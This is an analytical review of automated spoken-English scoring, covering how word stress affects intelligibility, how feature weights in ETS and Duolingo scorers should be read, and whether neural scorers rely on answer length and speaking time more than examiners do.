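A stress measure could be used to estimate a speaker's intelligibility, comprehensibility or accentedness. Intelligibility is how much of the speaker's message listeners understand, and researchers often test it by asking listeners to write down what they heard. Comprehensibility is how easy the speech is to understand, and accentedness is how far it differs from a native variety. Listeners usually rate both on a scale. Someone can have a strong accent and still be perfectly intelligible. The distinction between the three goes back to Munro and Derwing (1995), and *Teaching for Intelligibility* (2026), a review of pronunciation teaching, still uses it.

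Measures of intelligibility, ease of understanding and accent respond differently to word stress. In *Using lexical stress, speech rate, rhythm, and pauses to characterize and normalize*, 15 listeners with training in phonetics judged 405 recordings of people speaking English as a second language. They rated each recording for accent and for how easy it was to understand. The researchers measured intelligibility by combining a rating of how much the listeners understood with two transcription tasks. Four other people marked by hand whether each word of more than one syllable had the right stress.

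| Target | Relation to the share of words with correct stress |
|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Flat above about 70%, lower below it |
| Comprehensibility | Rises fairly steadily |
| Accentedness | No clear relation below 90%, less accented above it |

If these figures are right, a candidate who improves from 92% to 99% will sound more native and may be a little easier to follow, but listeners won't understand any more words. The thresholds are rough, since the researchers read them off smoothed curves and gave no margins of error. Trained phoneticians probably understand learners better than most people do, so the threshold for intelligibility could be higher for most listeners. Rhythm, measured as the standard deviation of syllable length, had only a marginal relation to any of the three.

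### Which stress errors cause trouble

These are correlations, and people who get the stress right tend to be better at other things too. *Deconstructing Comprehensibility* (Isaacs and Trofimovich, 2012) has the same problem. It compared 19 features of speech with listeners' ratings of 40 French speakers telling a story from pictures. The scale it proposed for teachers kept only one of the six pronunciation features, word stress, partly because it correlated so highly with ease of understanding. French has no word stress, so a speaker who has mastered it in English has probably mastered much else too.

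Experiments avoid this by changing only the stress. *Primary Stress and Intelligibility* (Hahn, 2004) tested sentence stress by playing North American undergraduates three versions of a talk by an international teaching assistant, with the main stress correct, misplaced or missing. The students recalled significantly more of the content when the stress was correct. This is good evidence that sentence stress helps communication, although it comes from one speaker and one kind of audience.

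In *Intelligibility and the Listener*, Field (2005) recorded two-syllable words with normal and shifted stress and asked native and non-native listeners of high-school age to write them down. Shifting the stress made words harder for both groups to recognise, especially when it moved to the second syllable. Slowiaczek (1990) had earlier shifted the stress in words with two full vowels, such as "angry". Native listeners identified "anGRY" as accurately as "ANgry" but took longer to repeat it.

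Ghosh and Levis tested whether vowels explain the difference. They recorded words of two to five syllables with normal stress and with stress shifts that changed no vowels ("ALternative"), one vowel ("PROgressive") or two ("eCOnomics"). The listeners, 38 native and 31 non-native speakers at an American university, judged whether each word was pronounced correctly and typed the word they thought the speaker meant. Shifts that changed no vowels didn't make the words harder for either group to identify. Seven of the native listeners judged every word correct when the stress had moved towards the start without changing a vowel. Words were harder to identify when two vowels changed, or when one changed and the stress moved towards the end.

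Field's results don't fully fit this. In some of his words, the weak vowel became a full one when the stress shifted, and according to Ghosh and Levis's own summary, this made the shift less harmful. Perhaps a stressed weak vowel is so unusual in English that listeners find a full vowel easier to interpret. Both experiments also used single words, without the context that normally helps listeners guess.

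### Speakers who stress syllables evenly

Jennifer Jenkins's Lingua Franca Core lists the pronunciation features that matter most when non-native speakers talk to each other in English. She left out word stress. She argued that it varies between native varieties of English, that its rules are too complex to teach, and that misplaced stress rarely causes misunderstanding unless it occurs with another error. On this view, a test that requires British or American stress penalises people whom most of the world's English speakers would understand.

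In *The Role Of Word Stress In English As A Lingua Franca*, McCrocklin replies that Jenkins relied on perhaps as little as a couple of hours of recorded interaction. McCrocklin adds that stress affects vowel quality and length, which are both on Jenkins's list. Their positions overlap when a speaker stresses the wrong syllable and a vowel changes with it. Jenkins can count a vowel error and McCrocklin a stress error, and both would expect the listener to struggle.

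Conversations from Southeast Asia support that reading. Lewis (2022), in *The Role of Lexical Stress in English as a Lingua Franca*, recorded 41 young professionals from nine countries as they described pictures to partners with other first languages. She then played clips back to the participants and asked what they had heard or said, because people often let a misunderstanding pass. Fewer than 2% of about 8,500 words with several syllables had unexpected stress. When speakers stressed all the syllables of a word about equally, the listener misunderstood in only 2 of 36 cases. Shifted stress caused more trouble, depending on the vowels:

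| Vowels changed by the shift | Misunderstood |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 43 |
| One | 5 of 35 |
| Two | 4 of 9 |
| Three | 2 of 2 |

Only 2 of 17 attempts at "photographer" had the expected pronunciation, and most speakers kept the "oh" of "photo", yet listeners understood almost all of the attempts. Losing a syllable was worse, contributing to a misunderstanding in 6 of 7 cases, such as "alarm clock" heard as "arm lock". The counts in the lower rows are tiny, and some of these words also had consonant errors. Still, the pattern among these listeners, who were trying to hold a conversation, matches the laboratory results.

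Southeast Asian listeners may understand such speech more easily than lecturers in Ohio because they are used to it, but some evidence suggests that the difference isn't large. Crowther and colleagues (2016) asked 26 French and Mandarin speakers to rate the 40 speakers from Isaacs and Trofimovich's study. Their ratings of accent and of how easy the speakers were to understand didn't differ from those of native listeners. But the study covered only French-accented English, and similar ratings don't guarantee that both groups understand the same words.

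This evidence is a problem for the usual measurements because software can most easily compare length, loudness and pitch across syllables, and misusing those cues does the least harm when the vowels stay the same. In the study of 405 recordings, even the people who marked stress by hand counted a word as wrong if all its syllables were stressed, though Lewis's listeners nearly always understood words stressed this way.

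### Duolingo's attempt to score intelligibility

Developers could avoid choosing a stress pattern by training a scorer on judgements of how intelligible speakers are. The scorer could then learn to ignore differences that don't make speakers harder to understand. Cai and colleagues, all six of whom work for Duolingo, describe the most developed attempt.

They used two recordings of about 30 seconds from each of 1,312 people who had taken the Duolingo English Test. The speakers had 29 first languages besides English, and the native English speakers came from Africa, South Asia and the Caribbean as well as Britain and North America. Four expert raters scored the recordings on a single scale from 1 to 6, which matched the European levels A1 to C2 and described overall control, individual sounds, and features such as stress and intonation. Most recordings received only one score, from one of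 two contracted raters.

The software transcribes a recording with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and converts the words into expected sounds. A neural network analyses the audio in slices of about 20 milliseconds and averages the slices within each sound. Another part of the network compares each average with a learned pattern for that sound, which allows for natural variation between speakers. The software uses these comparisons to calculate values for words, then for the whole stretch of speech, and finally a score.

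The researchers compared rankings using Spearman's ρ, which works like *r* but uses the order of the scores. They trained the scorer on four-fifths of the recordings and tested it on the rest, doing this five times.

| Source of the score | Spearman's ρ with the human ratings |
|---|---|
| A second human rater | 0.86 |
| Duolingo's new scorer | 0.82 |
| Microsoft's prosody score | 0.77 |
| Microsoft's overall pronunciation score | 0.75 |
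| Whisper's confidence in its transcript | 0.72 |
| The new design, trained on Mandarin speakers reading aloud | 0.71 |
| Goodness of pronunciation (how well the sounds fit the expected ones) | 0.66 |

Training the same design on different recordings and ratings raised ρ from 0.71 to 0.82, so the design alone doesn't explain the advantage. Some of the gain presumably comes from a better definition of pronunciation and a wider range of speakers. Some of it arises because Duolingo's scorer was trained on ratings from the same people whose scores it was then tested on predicting, and Microsoft's wasn't.

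The evidence doesn't fully support Duolingo's description of the model as built around "intelligibility, not imitation". The raters gave their opinion of each speaker, but nobody checked how many words a listener could write down. If the raters marked speakers down for having an even rhythm, despite understanding them easily, the scorer would learn to do the same and would still agree with the raters just as closely.

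It is also unclear how much the scorer uses stress. Cai and colleagues argue that the scorer accounts for stress and rhythm because the raters considered them, but they didn't test this by changing the stress in a recording. Averaging the slices within a sound may discard some information about the sound's length, one of the main cues to stress.

The scorer gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same human rating, so it had learned at least one thing unrelated to pronunciation. The gap was larger than for the other scorers. Windows recordings were slightly noisier and their speakers had lower ratings on average, so the researchers think the scorer came to associate poorer sound with poorer pronunciation. Duolingo says it has since balanced the training data and simulated different recording conditions, and that its live test uses an updated version, but its account includes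 no new bias figures.

### When stress should affect a score

If a test is meant to measure whether listeners understand the speaker, the case for scoring word stress is strongest when an error changes vowels. A missing syllable deserves at least as much attention, although it isn't strictly a stress error. Hahn's experiment gives a reason to score misplaced sentence stress too. A stress shift that leaves the vowels intact matters mainly if the test also rewards ease of understanding, and Slowiaczek's results suggest that even then the deduction should be small.

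There is much less reason to deduct points for evenly stressed syllables. A speaker who gives all four syllables of "photographer" similar stress, with clear vowels, departs from the American pattern but will probably be understood. A scorer that lowers the mark for this is using stress as a proxy for accent. Measures of rhythm and of the distance between stresses are especially open to this criticism because neither measures whether a listener could recognise the words.

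## What do scorers built from measured features reward?

A doubtful measure of rhythm or pausing does harm only if it affects the score. This should be easy to check in a feature-based scorer, because every measurement has a name and a weight. ETS researchers have published weights for models of the kind used in SpeechRater, ETS's scoring software. More than half of the weight goes to fluency, but the effect on a candidate's score has to be calculated.

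### How ETS chose the features

ETS first deployed SpeechRater in 2006 in online practice tests, where an inaccurate score does less harm than in a real test. According to Loukina and Yoon, the two main decisions in designing its scoring model are which features to use and how much weight to give each.

In 2008, Zechner and Xi, in *Towards Automatic Scoring of a Test of Spoken Language with Heterogeneous Task Types*, showed how ETS researchers made these decisions for another English test. One task gave candidates a minute to argue for an opinion. The software computed about 40 features, mostly to do with fluency. The researchers picked five that predicted raters' scores and covered as much as possible of the ability to communicate:

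- how well the sounds fitted the recogniser's model of speech
- the number of different words per second
- the number of silences per second
- repetitions as a share of all words
- how similar the vocabulary was to that of top-scoring answers

On about 700 new answers, scores that weighted the first four features equally correlated at 0.62 with a rater's scores. The correlation was 0.68 with experts' weights and 0.69 with weights fitted to the training scores. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.72 with each other.

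The fifth feature was meant to capture content, but adding it didn't improve the predictions. Speech recognition may be part of the reason, since the recogniser got only about 61% of the words right on this task. With that many errors, software can't reliably compare the content of two answers, but it can still detect pauses.

ETS kept adding features to SpeechRater over the software's first ten years. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) lists measures of pronunciation, prosody, vocabulary, grammar, content and discourse from that period. Version 5.0, which ETS deployed in 2016, still used linear regression (a weighted sum of the features) but had an improved method of selecting them.

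### How much weight fluency received

*Feature selection for automated speech scoring* (Loukina, Zechner and colleagues, 2015) compared features selected by an expert with features selected automatically. The data came from an English test with six speaking tasks. Raters gave each answer a single score from 1 to 4, taking into account intelligibility, grammar, vocabulary and topic development. The software measured 75 features, and the expert chose 12 of them.

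The automatic method, Lasso, selected 25 features. Ordinary regression finds the weights that minimize the squared prediction errors. Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, so a feature that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of zero. The researchers coded every feature so that a higher value should mean better speech, and they allowed no negative weights.

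To compare the two models, they put the features on a common scale, added up the weights in each group and divided each sum by the total.

| Aspect of speaking | Expert's 12 features | Lasso's 25 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 58% | 53% |
| Pronunciation | 10% | 15% |
| Prosody | 8% | 4% |
| Grammar | 16% | 10% |
| Vocabulary | 9% | 18% |
| Topic development | No features | No features |

Delivery (the first three rows) therefore made up 70% to 80% of the weight in both models. Neither model could measure topic development, although the raters considered it.

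On single answers, the expert's model correlated with a rater's scores at 0.61 and the Lasso model at 0.65, compared with 0.62 between two raters. When the researchers added up each speaker's scores across the test, the models' correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.84, below the roughly 0.9 the researchers expected between two raters. Adding up several answers cancels much of the random error in individual ratings, but it doesn't correct for anything the software misses every time, which probably includes topic development.

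### What goes with a high score

Individual timing measures correlate fairly well with human scores. *Features Measuring Fluency and Pronunciation* (Hsieh, Zechner and Xi, 2020) covers the measures that ETS uses. *Automated Speech Scoring System Under The Lens* (Bamdev, Grover and colleagues, 2021) reprints the ETS correlations beside its own, which come from about 8,000 answers to each of six questions. The people who gave these answers were mostly from the Philippines and were taking a test that screens job applicants.

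| Feature | ETS data | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate, pauses included (words per second) | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Pause frequency (silences per word) | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| Articulation rate | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Distance between stressed syllables, in seconds | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| Distance between stressed syllables, in syllables | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Stress frequency (share of syllables stressed) | 0.38 | 0.04 |
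| Ums and uhs per second | −0.23 | −0.14 |

Hsieh and Zechner's slides for a 2019 conference of EALTA, a European language-testing association, also give 0.45 for length of run.

Articulation rate has the best support of any timing cue as a sign of language ability, but it correlates less strongly with scores than speaking rate does. A model fitted to these scores would tend to give more weight to speaking rate, which includes every pause. Speaking rate doesn't reflect where in a clause the speaker stops, and neither do the pause measures that Handley and Wang list for Cambridge's early auto-marker.

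A measure of stress can partly reflect speed. In the ETS data, stress distance correlates with scores at −0.47 when measured in seconds and −0.37 when measured in syllables, which removes most of the effect of pace. The two measures explain 22% and 14% of the variance in scores, so speed and pausing may account for about a third of what the measure in seconds explains.

Stress frequency hardly correlates with scores in the job applicants' data. Bamdev and colleagues attribute this to their alignment software, which relies on fixed information about stress. ETS trained its own aligner to use the sound as well. If software takes each word's stress pattern from a dictionary, a "stress" feature reflects people's choice of words much more than their pronunciation.

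### Why a weight can mislead

Suppose a scorer uses only speaking rate and pause frequency, with the ETS correlations of 0.54 and −0.50. People who pause more also get through fewer words per second, so the two features overlap. Assume that they correlate at −0.70. The best-fitting weights, in standard deviations of score per standard deviation of the feature, are:

- speaking rate: (0.54 − 0.50 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = 0.19 ÷ 0.51 = 0.37
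- pause frequency: (−0.50 + 0.54 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = −0.12 ÷ 0.51 = −0.24

If the developer removed pause frequency from the scorer, the weight on speaking rate would rise to 0.54, even though the speakers and raters had not changed.

Calculated in the same way as Loukina and colleagues' percentages, speaking rate has 61% of the weight in the two-feature model. But very different percentages would predict the scores almost as well:

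| Share of weight on speaking rate | Share on pause frequency | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (best fit) | 39% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 39% | 61% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.54 |

Agreement with raters is therefore little evidence of which split of weights is right. Something similar happened with real data in Loukina and colleagues' study, where an expert gave grammar nearly twice the weight of vocabulary and the weights from Lasso regression were roughly the reverse.

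How much the predicted score rises with speaking rate depends on whether the candidate also pauses less often. A candidate whose speaking rate is one standard deviation above average will typically pause less often by 0.70 of a standard deviation. The predicted score is then higher by 0.37 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.54, the same as if the scorer used speaking rate alone. If someone instead shortens the silences in an average candidate's recording until the speaking rate rises by one standard deviation, but leaves the number of pauses the same, the predicted score rises by only 0.37.

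Real scorers have more than two overlapping features. Speeding up a whole recording by 10% raises words per second, silences per second and different words per second by 10%, and shortens the time between stresses. A developer might label these features as fluency, vocabulary and prosody. Zechner and Xi put different words per second under both fluency and vocabulary, so the percentage of a score attributed to fluency depends partly on how the developer sorts the features.

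The 58% in the expert's model means that if every feature improved by one standard deviation, 58% of the rise in the score would come from the fluency group. Fluency doesn't necessarily explain 58% of the differences between candidates. In the two-feature example, speaking rate separately accounts for 43% of the variance in predicted scores and pause frequency for 18%. The other 39% comes from their overlap, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them.

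Overlap between features can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose a scorer measures speed in both words and syllables per second, which correlate with scores at 0.54 and 0.50 and with each other at 0.95. The best-fitting weights are 0.67 for words and −0.13 for syllables, so the scorer appears to penalize producing more syllables per second, even though people who do so tend to get higher scores.

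When Loukina and colleagues fitted a model with all 75 features, about 45% of the weights were negative. Banning negative weights made the models easier to defend and lowered the correlation with human scores on single answers only slightly, from 0.67 to about 0.65. However, the ban ensures only that each feature counts in the same direction as its correlation with human scores, so it doesn't exclude proxies for language ability that correlate with those scores.

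### What happens when features are removed

Another way to judge the importance of features is to remove some, retrain the scorer and see how much worse its predictions get. Bamdev and colleagues did this with a scorer made of many small decision trees. They measured its agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which weights large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

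A scorer that had only the words of the answers averaged a kappa of 0.22 across the six questions. Adding the fluency features nearly doubled this, to 0.42. But removing fluency from the complete scorer lowered kappa by only 2.5% to 5.6%, while removing vocabulary and grammar lowered it by 7% to 13%.

The likely explanation is that other features can stand in for fluency. The vocabulary and grammar group included the total numbers of words, verbs and clauses, and people who speak faster usually say more in a timed answer. Removing a group of features and retraining shows whether the remaining features can replace it, but not how much the original scorer used it.

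Bamdev and colleagues also examined the trained scorer for one of the questions. They set the speaking rate of every answer to the same value, left the other features alone, and averaged the predicted scores, then repeated this with other rates. The average score rose gradually up to about 1.35 words per second and steeply up to about 2.4, then levelled off. This varying reward is an advantage over a weighted sum, which adds the same amount to the score for each extra word per second however fast someone already speaks. This way of examining a scorer is less dependable when features are correlated, because it includes combinations that rarely occur in real speech, such as a high speaking rate with long and frequent silences.

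They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides each prediction among the features. Higher predicted scores went with faster speech and more varied words, but also with more adverbs and a larger share of consonants in the sound. The raters' scoring guide covers coherence, which the scorer didn't measure, and doesn't mention adverbs or consonants, so the researchers overstate their results when they conclude that the scorer had learned the guide. The scorer's average kappa was also only 0.48, compared with about 0.73 between two raters.

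### A scorer that rewarded grammatical errors

Still, naming the features is useful, because people could not otherwise object to adverbs and consonants. In August 2025, Marchal, Stuiver and colleagues, in *Towards explainable automatic spoken language assessment*, described a linear model with 21 named features, based on the marking criteria for Dutch integration exams. They tested it on recordings from Speak & Improve, a practice platform for learners of English. Its overall scores correlated with human ones at 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 of a baseline model with many more parameters.

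In the full model, an answer with more grammatical errors got a higher predicted score if the other features stayed the same. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the number of errors may add no information once the model includes measures of fluency, and such overlap between features can produce this kind of reversal. Whatever the cause, they think including the number of errors makes the scoring less valid, and they say that only an explainable model reveals such a relationship. Researchers who already suspected the relationship could also detect it by adding errors to an answer and comparing the scores.

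The strongest predictor was the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript, followed by the variety of grammatical relations and the number of different words. No measure of speed or pausing was among the strongest, but pace may still have affected the score through the grammar and vocabulary measures, because both are totals that tend to rise when people say more.

Recogniser confidence is a questionable measure of pronunciation. Background noise sometimes lowered both the confidence and the predicted score for intelligible speech. In other cases, confidence was high for heavily accented speech that raters had marked down. Marchal and colleagues treat the resulting high scores as overestimates. But if the speech was easy to understand, the raters may have been scoring accent, and the software's scores may have been closer to what the test is meant to measure.

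The researchers consider the system not good enough for high-stakes tests. Its features also contain mistakes. For example, the grammar checker missed the error in "I am interested to improve my English speaking".

### When a scorer can't judge content

The main argument against feature-based scorers is that when they leave something out, they can give too much weight to the features they do measure. Without pause frequency, the two-feature scorer's weight on speaking rate rose from 0.37 to 0.54. Similarly, if a scorer doesn't measure topic development, and people who develop their ideas well also tend to speak faster, speaking rate takes on some of the weight that topic development would have had. The scorer still predicts well on average, but it overrates fast speakers with little to say and underrates slow speakers with good arguments.

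A test can reduce this problem by asking for predictable answers, because software can then check whether the words are right and rely less on timing. The SET-10, which later became Versant and now belongs to Pearson, had candidates read aloud, repeat and build sentences, give opposites and answer short questions. It also had open questions, but the software didn't score them. Zechner and Xi cite correlations of 0.73 to 0.88 between its scores and human scores on two other speaking tests.

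Timing still predicts scores well in such tests. de Wet, Muller and colleagues built a spoken test for advanced learners and scored it on timing and on how accurately the learners repeated sentences. The simplest measures agreed best with human opinion, and combining several improved the result only slightly, as one would expect if the measures overlap.

For several years, ETS relied on people to judge content. From August 2019, a human rater and SpeechRater both scored every spoken TOEFL answer. According to an ETS statement quoted by TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation website, the human raters judged content, meaning and language as a whole, while the software evaluated linguistic features.

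It is less clear how much human judgement affects an ordinary answer in the revised test. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements*, the company's AI engine scores the spoken answers. Manna and colleagues write that human raters step in when the engine's confidence is low or it has difficulty with an answer, but they also write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses.

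What the engine can measure therefore matters more than it did in 2019. Manna and colleagues give two examples of features for the organisation of interview answers: discourse coherence and the use of connectives such as "because". Neither shows whether the speaker answered the question. They list similarity to the question as a feature for the email-writing task but not for the interview. These are only examples, so the engine may measure it for the interview too. They also don't say whether the model is a weighted sum or something more flexible.

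## Do neural scorers lean on length and speaking time more than examiners do?

A neural scorer can respond to length or pace even if nobody gives it a word count or speech rate. In July 2026, three researchers at Cambridge reported that scores from two such systems follow answer length much more closely than examiners' scores do. Any scorer that predicts examiners' scores imperfectly would show some of that gap, so we have to calculate how much of it is a fault.

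### How length gets in

A transcript shows how much a candidate said and, in a timed test, also reflects pace. Suppose a candidate has 60 seconds, is silent for 15 of them and otherwise speaks at 2.4 words per second. The transcript has 108 words. If the same candidate paused for half as long and spoke at the same rate, it would have 126. A candidate who learns to pause less may therefore get a higher score even from a scorer that never receives the audio.

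An audio scorer gets timing from the sound. Many published ones use wav2vec 2.0, a network trained to work out the hidden parts of unlabelled speech recordings. The network turns each slice of about 20 milliseconds into a list of several hundred numbers. The scorer averages these lists over the whole answer, sometimes giving some slices more weight, and calculates a score from the result. A 20-second answer with 5 seconds of silence has about 1,000 slices, of which 250 are silent. If one of the numbers is close to 1 in silence and close to 0 in speech, its unweighted average is about 0.25, the share of silence in the answer.

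Something like this happens with real recordings. *An ASR-Free Fluency Scoring Approach with Self-Supervised Learning* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) sorted wav2vec's slices into 50 groups by similarity alone. Most of the groups matched particular speech sounds, and a wide range of them corresponded to silence, which made up about 19% of the recordings. A scorer given the slices and their groups, but no transcript or time stamps, predicted experts' ratings of Mandarin speakers' fluency with a correlation of 0.80. Seven hand-built measures of pace, pauses and disfluencies reached only 0.69, even with human transcripts.

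*Proficiency assessment of L2 spoken English using wav2vec 2.0* (Bannò and Matassoni, 2022) appears to be the first paper to use wav2vec 2.0, a neural network, to score overall speaking proficiency. On short talks by native speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories, its scorer chose the correct level out of five for 78% of answers, compared with 53% for a scorer that used human transcripts. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) argues that the largest gains from such networks are in timing, which hand-built measures already capture. That may be right for fluency ratings, but the 78% result doesn't show it, because the recordings also contain pronunciation, which the scorer could have used.

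Sound alone seems less useful at the top of the scale. Bannò, Knill and colleagues (2022), in *L2 proficiency assessment using self-supervised speech representations*, trained a wav2vec scorer on answers from 31,475 Linguaskill candidates. Its overall scores correlated with examiners' at 0.91, close to the 0.93 of a transcript scorer. But it was much less accurate on one-minute answers than on short ones, and it never predicted more than 4.6 on a scale that goes up to 6. They suspect that high marks depend more on what people say than on how they say it, and that wav2vec encodes little information about words.

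Finding a cue inside a network doesn't show that the score depends on it. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) uses small classifiers to find where wav2vec's layers encode speech sounds and stress. But in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) found that how easily an attribute could be recovered from a scorer's layers did not reliably indicate how much that attribute influenced the score.

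### Why a network might prefer the easy cue

Neural networks can rely more on a cue that is easy to extract than on one that predicts better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data with two features. The core feature indicated the right category 90% of the time. The other was usually less reliable, but the researchers made it easier to extract, for instance by making its signal many times larger. When its signal was large enough relative to the core feature's, the networks relied more on the easy feature even though it predicted less well. Deeper networks did this more, while linear models did it relatively little.

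Word count and speaking time are plausibly easy features for a neural scorer to learn, because telling speech from silence is far simpler than judging whether a reason supports an opinion.

Hermann and colleagues defined bias as a network's reliance on the easy feature minus an ideal classifier's reliance on it, because their two features were correlated and even an ideal classifier would use both. Applied to speaking tests, this definition would allow any use of word count that helps to predict examiners' scores, even if the ability being tested doesn't justify that use. In Duolingo's data, for example, Windows users had slightly lower pronunciation ratings on average, so an ideal predictor might give people lower scores for using Windows.

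### The Cambridge experiment

Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, used recordings from Speak & Improve, the Cambridge practice platform. Learners answer questions about themselves, give an opinion, describe a diagram and respond to questions on a topic. According to Knill, Nicholls and colleagues (2024), in *Speak & Improve Corpus 2025*, each answer has a limit of 10, 20 or 60 seconds, so the number of words is closely tied to words per second. Trained annotators, acting as examiners, gave each part of the test one overall mark. The marking criteria include "hesitation/extent" as well as language, coherence, pronunciation and task completion, so learners are meant to get some credit for saying more.

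The researchers trained two scorers on about 6,600 submissions, many of them only part of a test, and evaluated them on 300 complete tests. The transcript scorer used ModernBERT, a network pretrained on text, to score transcripts produced by the speech recogniser Whisper. The researchers trained ten copies of it separately and averaged their predictions. The audio scorer used wav2vec 2.0, and they trained only one copy because training on sound takes more computation. For comparison, they also had Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, score the transcripts without training on examiners' marks.

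They then calculated the correlation (Spearman's ρ) between each set of scores and features that are easy to compute from the recording or transcript.

| Feature | Examiners | ModernBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.659 | 0.872 | 0.780 | 0.733 |
| Number of different words | 0.680 | 0.911 | not reported | 0.792 |
| Speaking time in seconds | 0.450 | not reported | 0.705 | not reported |
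| Recogniser's average confidence | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.514 | 0.719 |
| Agreement with examiners | – | 0.758 | 0.612 | 0.755 |

Gao and colleagues say that a scorer has a shortcut when its predictions correlate with a feature much more strongly than examiners' scores do, but they don't say how much more. By this criterion, ModernBERT has a shortcut through word count (a correlation gap of 0.21) and wav2vec has one through speaking time (a gap of 0.26). Neither scorer's predictions correlate more strongly with recogniser confidence than examiners' scores do.

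### What the best possible predictor would do

If a scorer only counted words, its scores would correlate with word count at 1 and with examiners' scores at 0.659. The second correlation is lower because the scorer leaves out everything else that affects examiners' marks, including the examiners' own inconsistency. Every scorer leaves out some of these influences, so its predictions will usually correlate with a useful feature more strongly than examiners' marks do.

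If a scorer predicts as well as its input allows, a formula gives the size of the gap. Gao and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they publish the necessary figures. Let *y* be the examiner's score, *p* the best prediction of it, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, and *z* any feature that software could compute from the scorer's input. ModernBERT was trained to minimize this error.

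1. The error, *y* − *p*, can't correlate with *z*. If it did, adding or subtracting a little of *z* would make the error smaller, and *p* would not be the best prediction.
2. It follows that *p* and *y* have the same covariance with *z*. (Covariance is what a correlation is before dividing by the two standard deviations.)
3. For the same reason, the error can't correlate with *p*. This makes the standard deviation of *p* smaller than that of *y*, by a factor equal to corr(*y*, *p*).
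4. Dividing the same covariance by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger correlation:

corr(*p*, *z*) = corr(*y*, *z*) ÷ corr(*y*, *p*)

For ModernBERT and word count, the formula gives a correlation of 0.659 ÷ 0.758 = 0.869, and the observed correlation is 0.872. For the number of different words, it gives 0.680 ÷ 0.758 = 0.897, and the observed correlation is 0.911. A scorer that used length exactly as much as accurate prediction requires would show almost the whole gap between ModernBERT and the examiners. The gap alone therefore can't show that ModernBERT overuses length in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

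The formula is exact for Pearson correlations (the report's *r*), but the published figures are rank correlations. The difference probably matters little. In *Speak & Improve Challenge 2025* (Qian, Knill and colleagues, 2024), a similar transcript scorer agreed with examiners on the same corpus at 0.746 on one measure and 0.750 on the other. If all the quantities followed bell curves, converting the rank correlations to Pearson and back would change the prediction for word count from 0.869 to 0.865.

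The formula also implies that the gap should shrink as scorers become more accurate. Bannò and colleagues' transcript scorer agreed with examiners at 0.93 on Linguaskill. If a scorer matched that figure and word count still correlated with examiners' scores at 0.659, the best prediction would correlate with word count at only 0.71. Part of ModernBERT's apparent overreliance on word count is therefore due to its modest accuracy. About 87% of the marks in the Speak & Improve development set lie between B1 and the upper half of B2, which makes the candidates hard to rank.

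### Equally accurate, but less tied to length

Even so, a transcript scorer doesn't have to follow length this closely. Qwen agreed with examiners almost exactly as well as ModernBERT did, but its scores correlated with word count at only 0.733. As with the weights in a feature-based scorer, different mixes of cues can predict examiners' scores about equally well. Gao and colleagues think Qwen differs because it wasn't trained on this test, so it couldn't learn shortcuts specific to it, though they also see some bias towards long answers in its scores.

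Qwen uses length less than a scorer built to maximize agreement with examiners would. A predictor that was as accurate as Qwen and made the best use of word count would correlate with word count at 0.87. If the published figures are treated as ordinary correlations, the best-fitting weighted sum of Qwen's score and word count would agree with examiners at about 0.77, compared with 0.755 for Qwen's score alone, and would correlate with word count at about 0.85. Adding word count would thus raise agreement by less than 0.02 while moving Qwen most of the way to ModernBERT's dependence on length. The same calculation for ModernBERT gives word count a weight of almost zero, because its predictions already include the information that word count could add.

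Training scorers only to agree with examiners will therefore tend to favour ModernBERT's pattern. Whether the extra agreement is worth having depends on why examiners give higher marks to longer answers, which we can't learn from measuring agreement.

### Speaking time is a worse case

For wav2vec and speaking time, the formula gives 0.450 ÷ 0.612 = 0.735, slightly above the observed 0.705. This is weak evidence that the audio scorer leans on speaking time no more than examiners do, because the formula assumes a best predictor and this scorer is far from one. Counting the words in the transcript would rank candidates better (0.659) than the wav2vec scorer does (0.612). Putting word count into the formula therefore gives 0.659 ÷ 0.612 = 1.08, which is impossible for a correlation.

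A fairer comparison is with the best possible scorer built from the same audio. It would agree with examiners at least as well as ModernBERT does, because Whisper produced ModernBERT's transcripts from that audio. With agreement of at least 0.758, its correlation with speaking time would be at most 0.450 ÷ 0.758 = 0.59. The observed correlation, 0.705, is well above this.

As another check, we can use the published correlations, including 0.655 between word count and speaking time, to estimate how much each matters when the other stays the same. The weights below are in standard deviations of score per standard deviation of the feature. With 300 tests, each weight could be off by about 0.1.

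| Scores to predict | Weight on word count | Weight on speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

For the same number of words, examiners apparently gave no extra credit for time spent talking, but the audio scorer gave a good deal. Suppose two people each say 100 words in a minute, one speaking for 40 seconds of it and the other for 50. The second person articulates more slowly, at 2.0 words per second instead of 2.5. A high articulation rate is the timing cue with the best support as a sign of language ability, yet the audio scorer would tend to favour the slower speaker.

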